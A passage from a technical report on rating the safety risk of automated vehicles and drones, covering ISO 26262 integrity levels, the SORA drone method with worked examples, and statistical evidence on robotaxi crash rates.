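| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | A | A | C |
| Radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| Depot sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

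With access restricted, the higher speed raises two ratings by one level each. Removing the restriction at that speed raises all six ratings, five of them by two levels. Much of the risk reduction in this analysis therefore comes from the fence and gate, and the lower ratings are invalid if someone props the gate open. The speed limiter needs ASIL A even in the slowest situation, presumably because the van would no longer be in that situation if the limiter failed.

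Pandey and colleagues sensibly recommend starting with slow vans and restricted access, but they give no risk ratings for slow vans in places where people can walk freely. A depot manager would need those ratings in case a visitor wanders in.

They also do not publish the severity, exposure and controllability classes used for each rating, although the sum rule narrows them down. They give the ASIL C goals a severity of 3, so exposure and controllability must add up to 6. If vans meet people on almost every trip (exposure 4), the C rating is right only if at least 90% of people could avoid harm. If fewer could, the rating should be D. Alternatively, exposure and controllability could both be 3, but then they would need to explain why vans don't meet people on most trips.

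The B ratings for obstacle detection and braking are harder to accept. Pandey and colleagues justify them by saying that automatic emergency braking makes the situation more controllable. But emergency braking depends on both the obstacle detector and the brakes, so it cannot compensate for the loss of either. If it were left out of the assessment, controllability would be at least one class worse and the ratings would rise to C or D.

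The analysis also contains a timing mistake. It assumes that the van's sensors have a range of 10 metres. The van stops if it loses contact with the depot for more than three seconds, which the analysis gives as the time it takes to travel that distance at 15 mph. At that speed, the van would travel about 20 metres in three seconds. Its emergency braking should still work during those seconds, but at 25 mph, with a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14.5 metres to stop, which is more than the 10-metre range of its sensors.

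### Controllability without a driver

Monkhouse traces the car industry's use of controllability to European research projects in the early 1990s. Controllability assumes a driver who is aware of the road and can take over when a system shuts down. For example, one engine-control target limits unintended acceleration to 1.5 metres per second squared above what the driver requested, for no longer than a second, because a driver can respond to that. A driverless car has no driver to request acceleration or press the brake pedal.

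Assessors usually assume the worst controllability class. Schildbach expects controllability to rise to class 3 for most hazards in highly automated vehicles, which would move a malfunction with severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 1 from ASIL B to ASIL D. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) notes that engineers must also reanalyse parts inherited from older vehicles, because those parts now have to meet higher ASILs than they were designed for.

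Putting a person behind the wheel restores only some of the lost controllability. Monkhouse cites human-factors research showing that people are worse at monitoring an automated task than at doing it themselves, as the Tempe crash illustrates. Pedestrians and other drivers may still avoid a collision, and the definition of controllability quoted by Khastgir and colleagues includes them. Class 3 is therefore a cautious default that an assessor can argue against with evidence.

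Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose splitting controllability in two. "Transferability", T, rates how reliably the car can hand over to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. "Predictability", P, rates how well other road users can tell what the car will do before they have to react. Both run from 0 (best) to 3 (worst), and they combine as follows:

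C = min(3, T + penalty)

The penalty is 0 if P is 0 or 1; 1 if P is 2; and 2 if P is 3. Suppose a car reliably pulls onto the hard shoulder after a fault (T = 1) but sometimes signals one way and moves another (P = 2). Its combined class is 2. On a bridge with no shoulder, the car can only stop in its lane, so T rises to 2 and the combined class to 3. Shinde and colleagues call this difference between the designed and achievable fallback a gap. When a gap appears, the company has to qualify its claim, collect more evidence or restrict where the car operates.

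The proposal requires assessors to state what replaces the driver, which a blanket class 3 does not. But the formula is only illustrative, and it gives a combined class of 2 to a car with a perfect fallback and completely unpredictable driving. Shinde and colleagues also offer a stricter rule that takes the worse of T and P, which puts the same car in class 3.

Another danger is counting the backup system twice, first to lower the rating and then as the precaution that satisfies it. Shinde and colleagues forbid this unless the backup is part of the system's original definition and its availability is justified. They also say the new class should supplement ISO's own and never justify a lower ASIL. But they would report the new class in the controllability column, where a low class normally corresponds to a lower ASIL, so a company could easily misuse it.

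A team needs 299 independent successful tests in a row to show with 95% confidence that a fallback works at least 99% of the time, which is the threshold for controllability class 1. It would need to repeat these tests for each type of fault and set of operating conditions, and possibly again after an update.

### Exposure that the car chooses

Warg, Johansson and colleagues argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (2020) that engineers can't estimate an automated car's exposure from ordinary driving habits, as they can for a human driver, because the car's own decisions affect which situations it meets. If designers program the car to avoid braking harder than 3 metres per second squared for comfort, it will leave larger gaps and rarely need to brake harder than 4. A fault that limits braking to 4 then looks much less dangerous, as long as the car keeps driving that way.

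A change of route can also raise a hazard's risk level. Suppose a malfunction could kill a child outside a school, and nobody could prevent it (severity 3, controllability 3). If the car passes schools at drop-off time only a few times a year, exposure is 2 and the level is B. If a new route planner sends it past one on almost every trip, exposure is 4 and the level is D, even though the braking software hasn't changed. An assessor can avoid this by assuming exposure 4 from the start, or by enforcing a limit on routes that the planner cannot override.

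Warg and colleagues propose replacing the ratings with a "quantitative risk norm", which sets a maximum frequency for each level of harm. Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types, such as collisions with pedestrians below 10 km/h, and give each type a maximum frequency. For each level of harm, the contributions from all the types must total less than the norm's maximum.

Suppose the norm allows one moderate injury per 10 million hours. Engineers allow two low-speed pedestrian collisions in that time, 30% of which cause moderate injuries, and one faster collision, with a 50% chance of a moderate injury. The expected number of moderate injuries is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which exceeds the norm. Cutting the allowance for low-speed collisions to 1.5 reduces the expected number to 0.95.

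The budget covers every cause of a collision, whether a broken chip, a coding error or a weak camera. It also prevents a problem with ASILs, where a goal at level A can break down into thousands of software parts that each need to meet only level A, even though any of them could cause the accident.

Engineers use exposure again when they design the car to meet the budget. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) divides the average time between encounters with pedestrians by the required time between collisions, which gives the share of encounters in which the car may fail. If a car meets a pedestrian in its path every 10 hours and may hit one every 10 million hours, it can fail in one encounter in a million. On a motorway with an encounter every 1,000 hours, it could fail in one in 10,000. In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative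 Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues propose checking the budget while the car drives, using its current capabilities and surroundings.

Warg and colleagues accept that the idea is controversial, since a company would have to state how many people its cars may kill or injure per hour of driving. They reply that existing standards already accept some deaths without giving the number. A total can also hide unfairness, and they say it would hardly be acceptable to assign all the permitted deaths to children just because they are harder to avoid. The method also needs reliable frequencies, which are hardest to obtain for the rarest and most serious accidents.

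### Integrity levels and learned components

An ASIL sets targets for random hardware faults. Schildbach gives the limit for ASIL D as 10 faults per billion hours. Software doesn't wear out or fail at random, so for software the ASIL determines the development and testing methods. Neither the hardware targets nor the software methods measure how often a correctly programmed detector fails to recognise someone.

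Suppose a detector encounters ten pedestrians an hour and misses one in 10,000. On average, it misses someone every 1,000 hours, which is 100,000 times as often as the hardware limit allows for faults. Most misses may be harmless, but the detector could still miss people this often even if its computer and code met every ASIL D requirement. Similarly, the depot's emergency buttons stop only vans within 10 metres. Building them to ASIL C would make them more reliable, but they still would not stop a van approaching from 12 metres away.

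ISO 21448 covers this kind of shortcoming, but according to *Risk Management Core* (2023), the standard mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. Engineers therefore need a separate target for the detector's errors in stated operating conditions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) offers one way to set this target from the share of driving time spent in a scenario, the rate of dangerous behaviour there and the probability that this behaviour leads to a collision.

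Frequent updates make such targets harder to verify. Schildbach notes that, strictly speaking, a system must stay unchanged during statistical testing. ISO 26262 lets a company rely on a component's record in use, but the incident rate must be below one per million hours for ASIL A and one per billion for ASIL D. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day accumulates about 300,000 hours a month. If the company replaces its detector every month, no version will accumulate enough hours to qualify even for ASIL A, unless the company can show that hours from earlier versions still count.

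## Rating the risk of a drone flight

Aviation regulators rate a drone flight partly by how many people are beneath it. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national regulators, sets out version 2.5 of the method in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). SORA covers the "specific" category of flights, which are riskier than ordinary hobby flying but don't need a fully certified aircraft. The operator assesses the risk, and the national authority decides whether to approve the operation.

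HAZOP and FMEA produce long lists of deviations and failures. SORA instead starts from one event, loss of control of the operation, and rates the flight by who is below and what else is in the air. Loss of control means that the outcome depends largely on luck, or that the crew's contingency procedures can't deal with the situation. It includes crashing, leaving the approved airspace, and leaving the route when the pilot cannot correct it. A broken propeller and a software error can both lead to this event, so the operator can rate the flight without first estimating how often each fault occurs.

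SORA counts only deaths among people not involved in the operation. If a propeller could cut a worker who loads parcels, the employer has to cover that in its ordinary workplace assessment. The method also leaves out privacy, damage to critical infrastructure and, for now, collisions between two drones.

### The ten steps

1. Describe the operation. The operator maps the area for normal flight, a contingency margin around it, and a ground risk buffer where a drone out of control should come down. A simple buffer is as wide as the drone's height above the ground.
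2. Find the ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density in the mapped area, including the buffer.
3. Subtract points for measures that protect people on the ground.
4. Find the air risk class, from ARC-a to ARC-d, which rises with the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft.
5. Lower the air risk class if limits on time or place make such meetings rarer.
6. Choose a way to avoid other aircraft during the flight. ARC-a has no requirement, and ARC-d has the strictest.
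7. Combine ground and air risk into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI.
8. Work out how reliably the drone must stay inside its area.
9. Look up how strictly the operation must meet each of 17 safety objectives.
10. Assemble the evidence for the authority.

Step 2 uses this table. The operator takes the leftmost column that fits both the drone's size and its speed.

| Highest density (people per km²) | 1 m, 25 m/s | 3 m, 35 m/s | 8 m, 75 m/s | 20 m, 120 m/s | 40 m, 200 m/s |
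|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area, no outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Below 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Below 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Below 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Below 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Below 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Above 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

The speed used in the rating is the highest the designer allows the drone to reach, even if the operator plans to fly slower. A drone of 250 grams or less that cannot exceed 25 m/s is in class 1 wherever it flies.

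Step 7 combines the final ground class with the air class:

| Air class | Ground class 2 or less | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Above class 7, the operation belongs in the certified category.

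The SAIL sets a level of "robustness" for each safety objective. At low robustness, the operator declares that it has met the objective. At medium, the operator supplies evidence such as test results, and at high, a competent third party verifies the claim. Robustness is the lower of two ratings, one for how well a measure works and one for how well the evidence supports it. An excellent parachute with no test results therefore has low robustness, which earns no points in step 3.

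### The arithmetic behind the ground table

SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which JARUS chose to match crewed aviation. For mid-air collisions, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours in mainly uncontrolled airspace and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

A simplified version of the ground model multiplies four quantities:

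deaths per flight hour = λ × A × D × s

Here λ is the rate of loss of control per flight hour, A is the area in which the crash could kill someone, D is the population density, and s is the share of people still exposed after mitigation. The formula assumes that everyone exposed in the impact area dies. If T is the target, the highest permitted rate of loss of control is:

λ = T / (A × D × s)

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) gives the impact area used for each of the five columns: 6.5, 65, 650, 6,500 and 65,000 square metres. Each area is ten times the one before, and the limits of the density bands also increase tenfold, so moving one column right or one band down usually adds one class. Each point subtracted for mitigation likewise represents a cut in risk of roughly 90%.

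EASA also publishes formulas for a particular drone's impact area. Take a winged drone that is 2.5 metres across, weighs 20 kg and cruises at 30 m/s:

1. The model treats a person as 1.8 metres tall with a radius of 0.3 metres. Adding that radius to half the wingspan gives a danger zone extending 1.55 metres to each side of the drone's path.
2. The drone glides down at 35 degrees, so it covers 1.8 / tan 35° = 2.6 metres between head height and the ground.
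3. It keeps 65% of its horizontal speed after impact, about 16 m/s, and slides. Friction slows it at about 7.4 metres per second squared. The model treats the drone as lethal until its energy falls to 290 joules, which for 20 kg means 5.4 m/s. By then it has slid 15.4 metres.
4. The danger zone is a strip 3.1 metres wide and 17.9 metres long, plus a circle of radius 1.55 metres, or about 63 square metres in all. Multiplying by 0.6 to allow for obstacles leaves 38.

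The result is between 6.5 and 65, so the drone stays in the 3-metre column. In EASA's example, a 3.4-metre drone would normally belong in the 8-metre column, but its calculated impact area is only 62 square metres, so it can use the 3-metre column and drop one class.

The calculated impact area jumps at one metre because the formulas include a sliding distance only for drones larger than that. A 10 kg drone flying at 25 m/s has an impact area of 5.1 square metres if it is 1.00 metre across and 11.5 square metres if it is 1.01 metres across. The Drone Industry Association Switzerland complained about a jump of this kind in comments published by EASA. The ratings of drones this close to a boundary should be reviewed again, whether the drones are above or below it.

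### A delivery drone over a suburb

Suppose the 2.5-metre drone delivers parcels over a British suburb, beyond the pilot's sight and in uncontrolled airspace. Its top speed is 30 m/s, and the densest part of the mapped area has 3,000 people per square kilometre.

The initial air risk class (ARC) comes from *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, in the text that applied until October 2026. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) gives uncontrolled airspace an initial class of ARC-c, even below 500 feet, because unknown aircraft may fly there without warning.

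| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class | 3-metre column, below 5,000 people per km² | 6 |
| Mitigation | Drone would not break into a house, so buildings shelter people (−1) | 5 |
| Air risk class | Uncontrolled airspace, no limits claimed | ARC-c |
| Avoiding aircraft | ARC-c | Medium requirement |
| SAIL | Ground class 5, ARC-c | IV |
| Containment | No crowd above 400,000 within 1 km | Low |
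| Safety objectives | SAIL IV | 4 high, 12 medium, 1 low |

The four objectives at high robustness concern the operator's competence, its procedures, the outside services it relies on, and the drone's ability to cope with bad conditions.

To decide how strong containment must be, the operator considers the ground the drone could reach in three minutes at top speed, which here extends 5.4 km around the flight area. The operator uses the average population density there because a drone that is out of control could fly in any direction. Containment can be weaker at a higher SAIL, since loss of control should then be rarer.

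Multiplying 65 by the table's impact area of 0.003 gives 0.195 people in the path of a crash. Sheltering cuts this to about 0.02, so the permitted rate is one loss of control in roughly 20,000 flight hours. Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, which is in the Estonian transport authority's register and uses terms from SORA 2.0, takes the permitted rate for each SAIL as 10^−SAIL per flight hour. For SAIL IV, that is one loss of control in 10,000 hours, which would mean about two deaths per million hours instead of one.

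The figure falls to 1.1 with the drone's own impact area of 38 square metres, and rises to 3.3 with the full 65 square metres at the top of the density band. The tables are therefore accurate to within a factor of a few at best, and their rounding sometimes understates the risk to people below. JARUS says that a SAIL "is not quantitative", although it also says the levels correspond to a maximum rate of loss of control.

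If a new block of flats raised the highest density on the route to 6,000 people per square kilometre and the other inputs stayed the same, the ground class would rise to 7, or 6 after sheltering, and the SAIL would become V. The number of objectives at high robustness would rise from 4 to 14, and the permitted rate of loss of control would fall tenfold.

The rating is the same even if the drone passes the flats in a few seconds. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* reports that operators have tended to average the density along a route, which would probably have kept this flight at SAIL IV. According to SORA's technical annex, averaging is more suitable for crewed aviation, where the passengers are exposed for the whole flight. JARUS's choice not to average protects the residents of the flats, but makes the rating depend heavily on one square of a map.

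A parachute that lowers the ground class by one point would bring the flight past the flats back to SAIL IV. On the original route, it would lower the ground class from 5 to 4, but the SAIL would stay at IV because of the air risk. To reach SAIL III, the operator would also have to reduce the air class to ARC-b. The parachute would still protect people on the original route, even though it would not lower the SAIL. The operator must also recalculate the ground risk buffer, since a drone under a parachute can drift.

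### Where regulators use it

The EU adopted its version of SORA 2.5 in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Following SORA is therefore an accepted way to meet the legal duty to assess an operation's risk.

*Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (Mortimer, 2025) gives 23 April 2025 as the date the UK SORA took effect. The UK CAA's *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (2026) followed in July 2026, and its changes to the main text apply from 1 October. Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA* quotes the regulator as saying the changes clarify the methodology and the evidence it expects.

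The UK CAA treats an application that follows the method as meeting JARUS's safety targets. Those targets still rest partly on assumptions, which the CAA and JARUS are checking using newer accident data.

On 3 December 2026, the United States still had no final rule for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed the rule, Part 108, in August 2025. The White House office that reviews regulations had held the final version since 10 July 2026, and the legal deadline was 7 December.

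British SORA does not directly count a crewed aircraft's ability to avoid the drone. The proposed Part 108, by contrast, would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions near airports and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on these right-of-way rules in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

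### Learned navigation across a fleet

JARUS says that SORA applies to "all levels of automation", but EASA's list of what the method covers omits that statement. None of the 17 safety objectives mentions training data or learned behaviour, though a learned component would come under the general objective that designers consider system safety and reliability. At SAIL I and II, operators do not normally have to show the authority that they have met this objective. At SAIL II, JARUS points to extra guidance for novel or complex designs with very little operating experience, which could easily include a new learned navigation system.

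Aviation regulators have published separate work on machine learning. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) cites a report by EASA and the company Daedalean on design assurance for neural networks. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) cites EASA's March 2024 guidance for "Level 1 and 2" machine-learning applications. SORA's own document list includes neither, so an operator has to work out how evidence about a neural network would support a given SAIL.

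Small drones also start with less design evidence than airliners. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) notes that drone regulations do not usually require the same depth of development and safety assessment. It also notes that safety cases typically reflect what engineers understood at design time. That understanding may be out of date if a drone's navigation software changes after approval.

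A bigger problem is that SORA's target is an average per flight hour, which doesn't reflect whether failures happen together. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 delivery drones flies over suburbs like the one above. Each drone loses control once in 10,000 flight hours, and each crash kills 0.02 people on average.

If the failures are unrelated, the fleet loses one drone about every ten hours, and about 20 people die over 10,000 hours of fleet flying. Suppose instead that all 1,000 drones navigate by camera, using software trained on summer images, and the first heavy snow brings them all down on one morning. If that happens once in 10,000 hours, the average number of deaths is the same, but all 20 come at once. A regulator, and certainly the public, might reasonably find that less acceptable.

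JARUS recommends looking for failures that drones could have in common when several fly relative to each other, as in a light show. The same check makes sense for drones that fly miles apart but share software. The UK CAA requires operators to contact it separately about flying several drones at once, which gives it a chance to ask about such failures.

Learned software can also affect where a drone crashes. SORA's calculation treats the crash site as independent of where people are. Suppose a learned detector selects emergency landing sites and is more likely to select flat, open ground. It might select a school playing field where 300 children are spread over one hectare. That is 30,000 people per square kilometre, ten times the density in the example, and none of them is under a roof, so the sheltering credit does not apply either. The expected number of deaths from that landing is therefore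 about 100 times the number assumed in the rating. An operator could reduce this risk by marking such fields as forbidden landing sites and testing the detector on crowded ground.

### Would two assessors agree?

SORA's tables leave less room for opinion than the car industry's classes for severity, exposure and controllability. Two people who enter the same drone size, speed, population density and mitigations will get the same ground risk class, so any disagreement is more likely to be about the inputs.

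Assessors can rate the same flight differently if they use different population maps. If one assessor's map shows 4,800 people per square kilometre and another's shows 5,300, the delivery drone gets SAIL IV with the first and SAIL V with the second. JARUS advises authorities to name the maps that operators should use, and suggests map squares at least 200 metres wide for flights up to 152 metres high. EASA has published guidelines for common maps. The current European maps give a single value for each area, so they show the same density for a school at noon and at midnight.

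Assessors also use judgement when they decide whether a parachute's test results are good enough, or whether limits on flying times lower the air risk. The British amendment aims at "consistent assessment outcomes", which suggests that the CAA thought assessments could be more consistent, but it does not measure how often assessors disagree. An experiment like the one in which separate groups rated the same driverless pod could measure this for SORA, but nobody seems to have published one.

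The closest evidence is a comparison of two editions of the method. *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models* (del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov, 2025) found that the initial ground class for the same kind of flight could differ by up to three points between editions. In one example, the SAIL for a drone less than a metre across flying over a densely populated city rises from II under the old edition to IV under the new one. Del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov work in the drone industry and want regulators to ease some of the new requirements, but anyone can check their comparison against the published tables. An authority comparing two SAILs therefore needs to know which edition produced each one.

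## Evidence on likelihood, and how much risk is acceptable

A delivery drone at SAIL IV is allowed to lose control about once in 10,000 flight hours. Its operator needs evidence that the true rate is no higher, which is hard to get by counting such rare events.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, and a fleet drives n miles without one. An engineer can work out what this proves in four steps:

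1. Over n miles, a fleet with rate r would have rn accidents on average.
2. Its chance of having none is e^(−rn).
3. For 95% confidence, that chance must be 5% or less, so at the limit e^(−rn) = 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives rn = 3.0, so n is about 3/r.

The drone therefore needs about 30,000 flight hours without a loss of control. The 95% means that a machine with a true rate above r would pass the test no more than one time in 20.

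In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news report on their work, they started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to 4.74 divided by the rate, or about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release.

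Factory vehicles can have even more demanding targets. If a manufacturer promises no more than one collision per million years of operation, it needs three million vehicle-years without a collision to demonstrate this, which would take a fleet of 1,000 vehicles 3,000 years. Five years without a collision in a fleet of 100 shows only that collisions happen less than once in 167 vehicle-years, a limit 6,000 times looser than the target. The manufacturer has to break the accident into events it can test separately, such as a worker stepping into the vehicle's path and each safeguard failing, and measure how often each happens.

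### The robotaxi record

In 2016 no company had driven close to 275 million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That record does not meet the 2016 test, because people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, and those deaths count regardless of who was to blame. Even with only one death, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

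Injuries are more common, so data on them can support firmer conclusions. The two most useful sets of figures are from 2026. The larger was produced by Waymo, using methods that its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. The other comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

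| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
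| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |

The counts and intervals in Waymo's rows are derived from its published totals and percentages, with the human benchmark treated as exact. The intervals reflect only chance variation in the counts. The count of three serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo leaves a case out of that row until it has the police report.

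Both studies depend heavily on the human benchmark. Until June 2025, Waymo had to report even minor contact to NHTSA. The rules now set a minimum level of property damage, but Waymo must still report every crash with an alleged injury. Human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo corrects its any-injury benchmark for underreporting. Without the correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

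Teoh and colleagues handled the reporting problem differently. They started with 1,692 crash reports from all companies and removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, which left 736. The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver. These judgements are subjective, but they probably don't make Waymo look safer than it is, since the reports mention the police in only 68% of the crashes the researchers were most confident about.

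The two studies reach almost the same figure for injuries, but from very different benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and most of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's crash rate is also lower in their study, at 0.31 against 0.67, because they left out minor injuries that a person might not have reported. The agreement is reassuring about the direction and rough size of the effect, but neither percentage is precise to the second digit.

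Insurance claims support the same conclusion. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

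### The critics

Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) concludes "We Don't Know", partly because, according to Gizmodo, much of the evidence comes from Waymo. The IIHS study partly addresses this objection because its researchers selected the crashes themselves, but they still relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by companies. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that many of the flaws in the data make Waymo look worse, since its crashes are more likely to be reported to the police and insurers.

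About half the Waymos in the IIHS study's 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo points out that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore probably don't explain most of the difference in injury crashes.

A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with a tougher benchmark, New York's for-hire vehicles. According to Gothamist, it found that Waymo's cars across the country had crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times the rate of those vehicles. The researchers mention discrepancies in the city's data. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, adds that one crash makes up a third of the report's statistical case. In that crash, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red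 light in San Francisco. It pushed one of them into an empty, stationary Waymo, and someone in the pushed car was killed.

If the figure of 1.5 is based on three crashes, its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, so Waymo could be much safer or much more dangerous than New York's professional drivers. Comparing robotaxis with professional drivers is still a good idea, because those are the drivers they are most likely to replace. Waymo says no public data allow such a comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

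There is even less evidence for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all reporting companies. This can show whether a company has an unusually large share of rear-end crashes, for example, but not how often its cars crash.

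### What pooled miles leave out

The fleet's 271 million miles include very little experience of rare situations. If a situation occurs once every 10 million miles, the fleet has encountered it about 27 times. Handling all 27 correctly would show only that the cars fail in fewer than about 11% of such encounters.

An average crash rate would hardly reflect whether a car can recognise that someone is under it, because the situation is rare. It can still cause severe injuries, as it did in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. According to Bloomberg, the robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned underneath.

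Evidence is also lacking for new cities. When Teoh and colleagues looked at Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, and its figures now show 84% fewer injury crashes. Nobody could have known this in advance, so the early doubt was justified. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways.

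Insurers deal with thin local data through credibility weighting:

estimated rate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × rate elsewhere

Z rises from 0 towards 1 as local experience accumulates. The method is sensible for setting a premium, but it assumes the new city resembles the old ones. A safety decision requires testing that assumption, for example by checking whether the cars have driven alongside trams.

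The pooled total can also hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet has driven 270 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million, and a new software version doubles that rate. After five million miles, the new version has had about seven crashes instead of three or four, but the pooled rate has risen only from 0.67 to 0.68. Even someone who looked at the new version separately might not be sure it was worse, because seven or more crashes would happen by chance about one time in 20 even if the rate had not changed.

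Waymo combines crash data from all its software versions because splitting the data by version would weaken the statistics. It relies on a separate review to decide whether each version is ready for release. The crash record is therefore evidence that past reviews worked reasonably well, but only indirect evidence about the latest version.

### Simulation and near misses

Test miles can be accumulated much faster in simulation than on roads. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator with realistic traffic and reports a test of the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 runs, the simulated vehicle crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

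That result is good evidence that the software had problems, but it doesn't reliably show how often the software would crash on a real road. The simulator gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so the test left out perception errors. On the other hand, simulated drivers may be worse than real ones at avoiding a car that behaves oddly. The paper says that the results validate the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates, but validating it would require comparing its estimate with the same software's crash record on real roads.

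Waymo replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are impressive, but the simulations did not test crashes that only a machine would cause, because human crash records contain none.

Developers can test a simulator by using it to predict events common enough to count, such as hard braking or minor contact, and checking the predictions against driving records. If the predictions are wrong, there is little reason to trust the simulator's crash estimate. Even a simulator that predicts these events accurately could be wrong about severe crashes, which may have different causes.

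Near misses are also much more common than accidents, so a factory can use them to estimate its collision rate before anyone is hurt. If its vehicles have 400 near misses a year, and past records suggest one collision for every 2,000 near misses, the estimate is 0.2 collisions a year, or one every five years.

The weak point is the ratio of one in 2,000, which may come from forklifts with human drivers or from older software. An update that makes vehicles pass people more closely but more precisely could double the near misses without adding any collisions. A more dangerous update could reduce the number of near misses logged. If the person detector stops recognising people who are crouching, the vehicle will neither brake for them nor log a near miss. The count therefore needs a source that doesn't depend on the vehicle's own detector, such as ceiling cameras or staff reports, although a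 rise in staff reports may only mean that people have become more willing to report.

### HSE's limits

Once an assessor has an estimate, somebody has to decide whether it is low enough. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives numerical guidelines for one person's risk of death in a year:

- Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, the risk is normally unacceptable.
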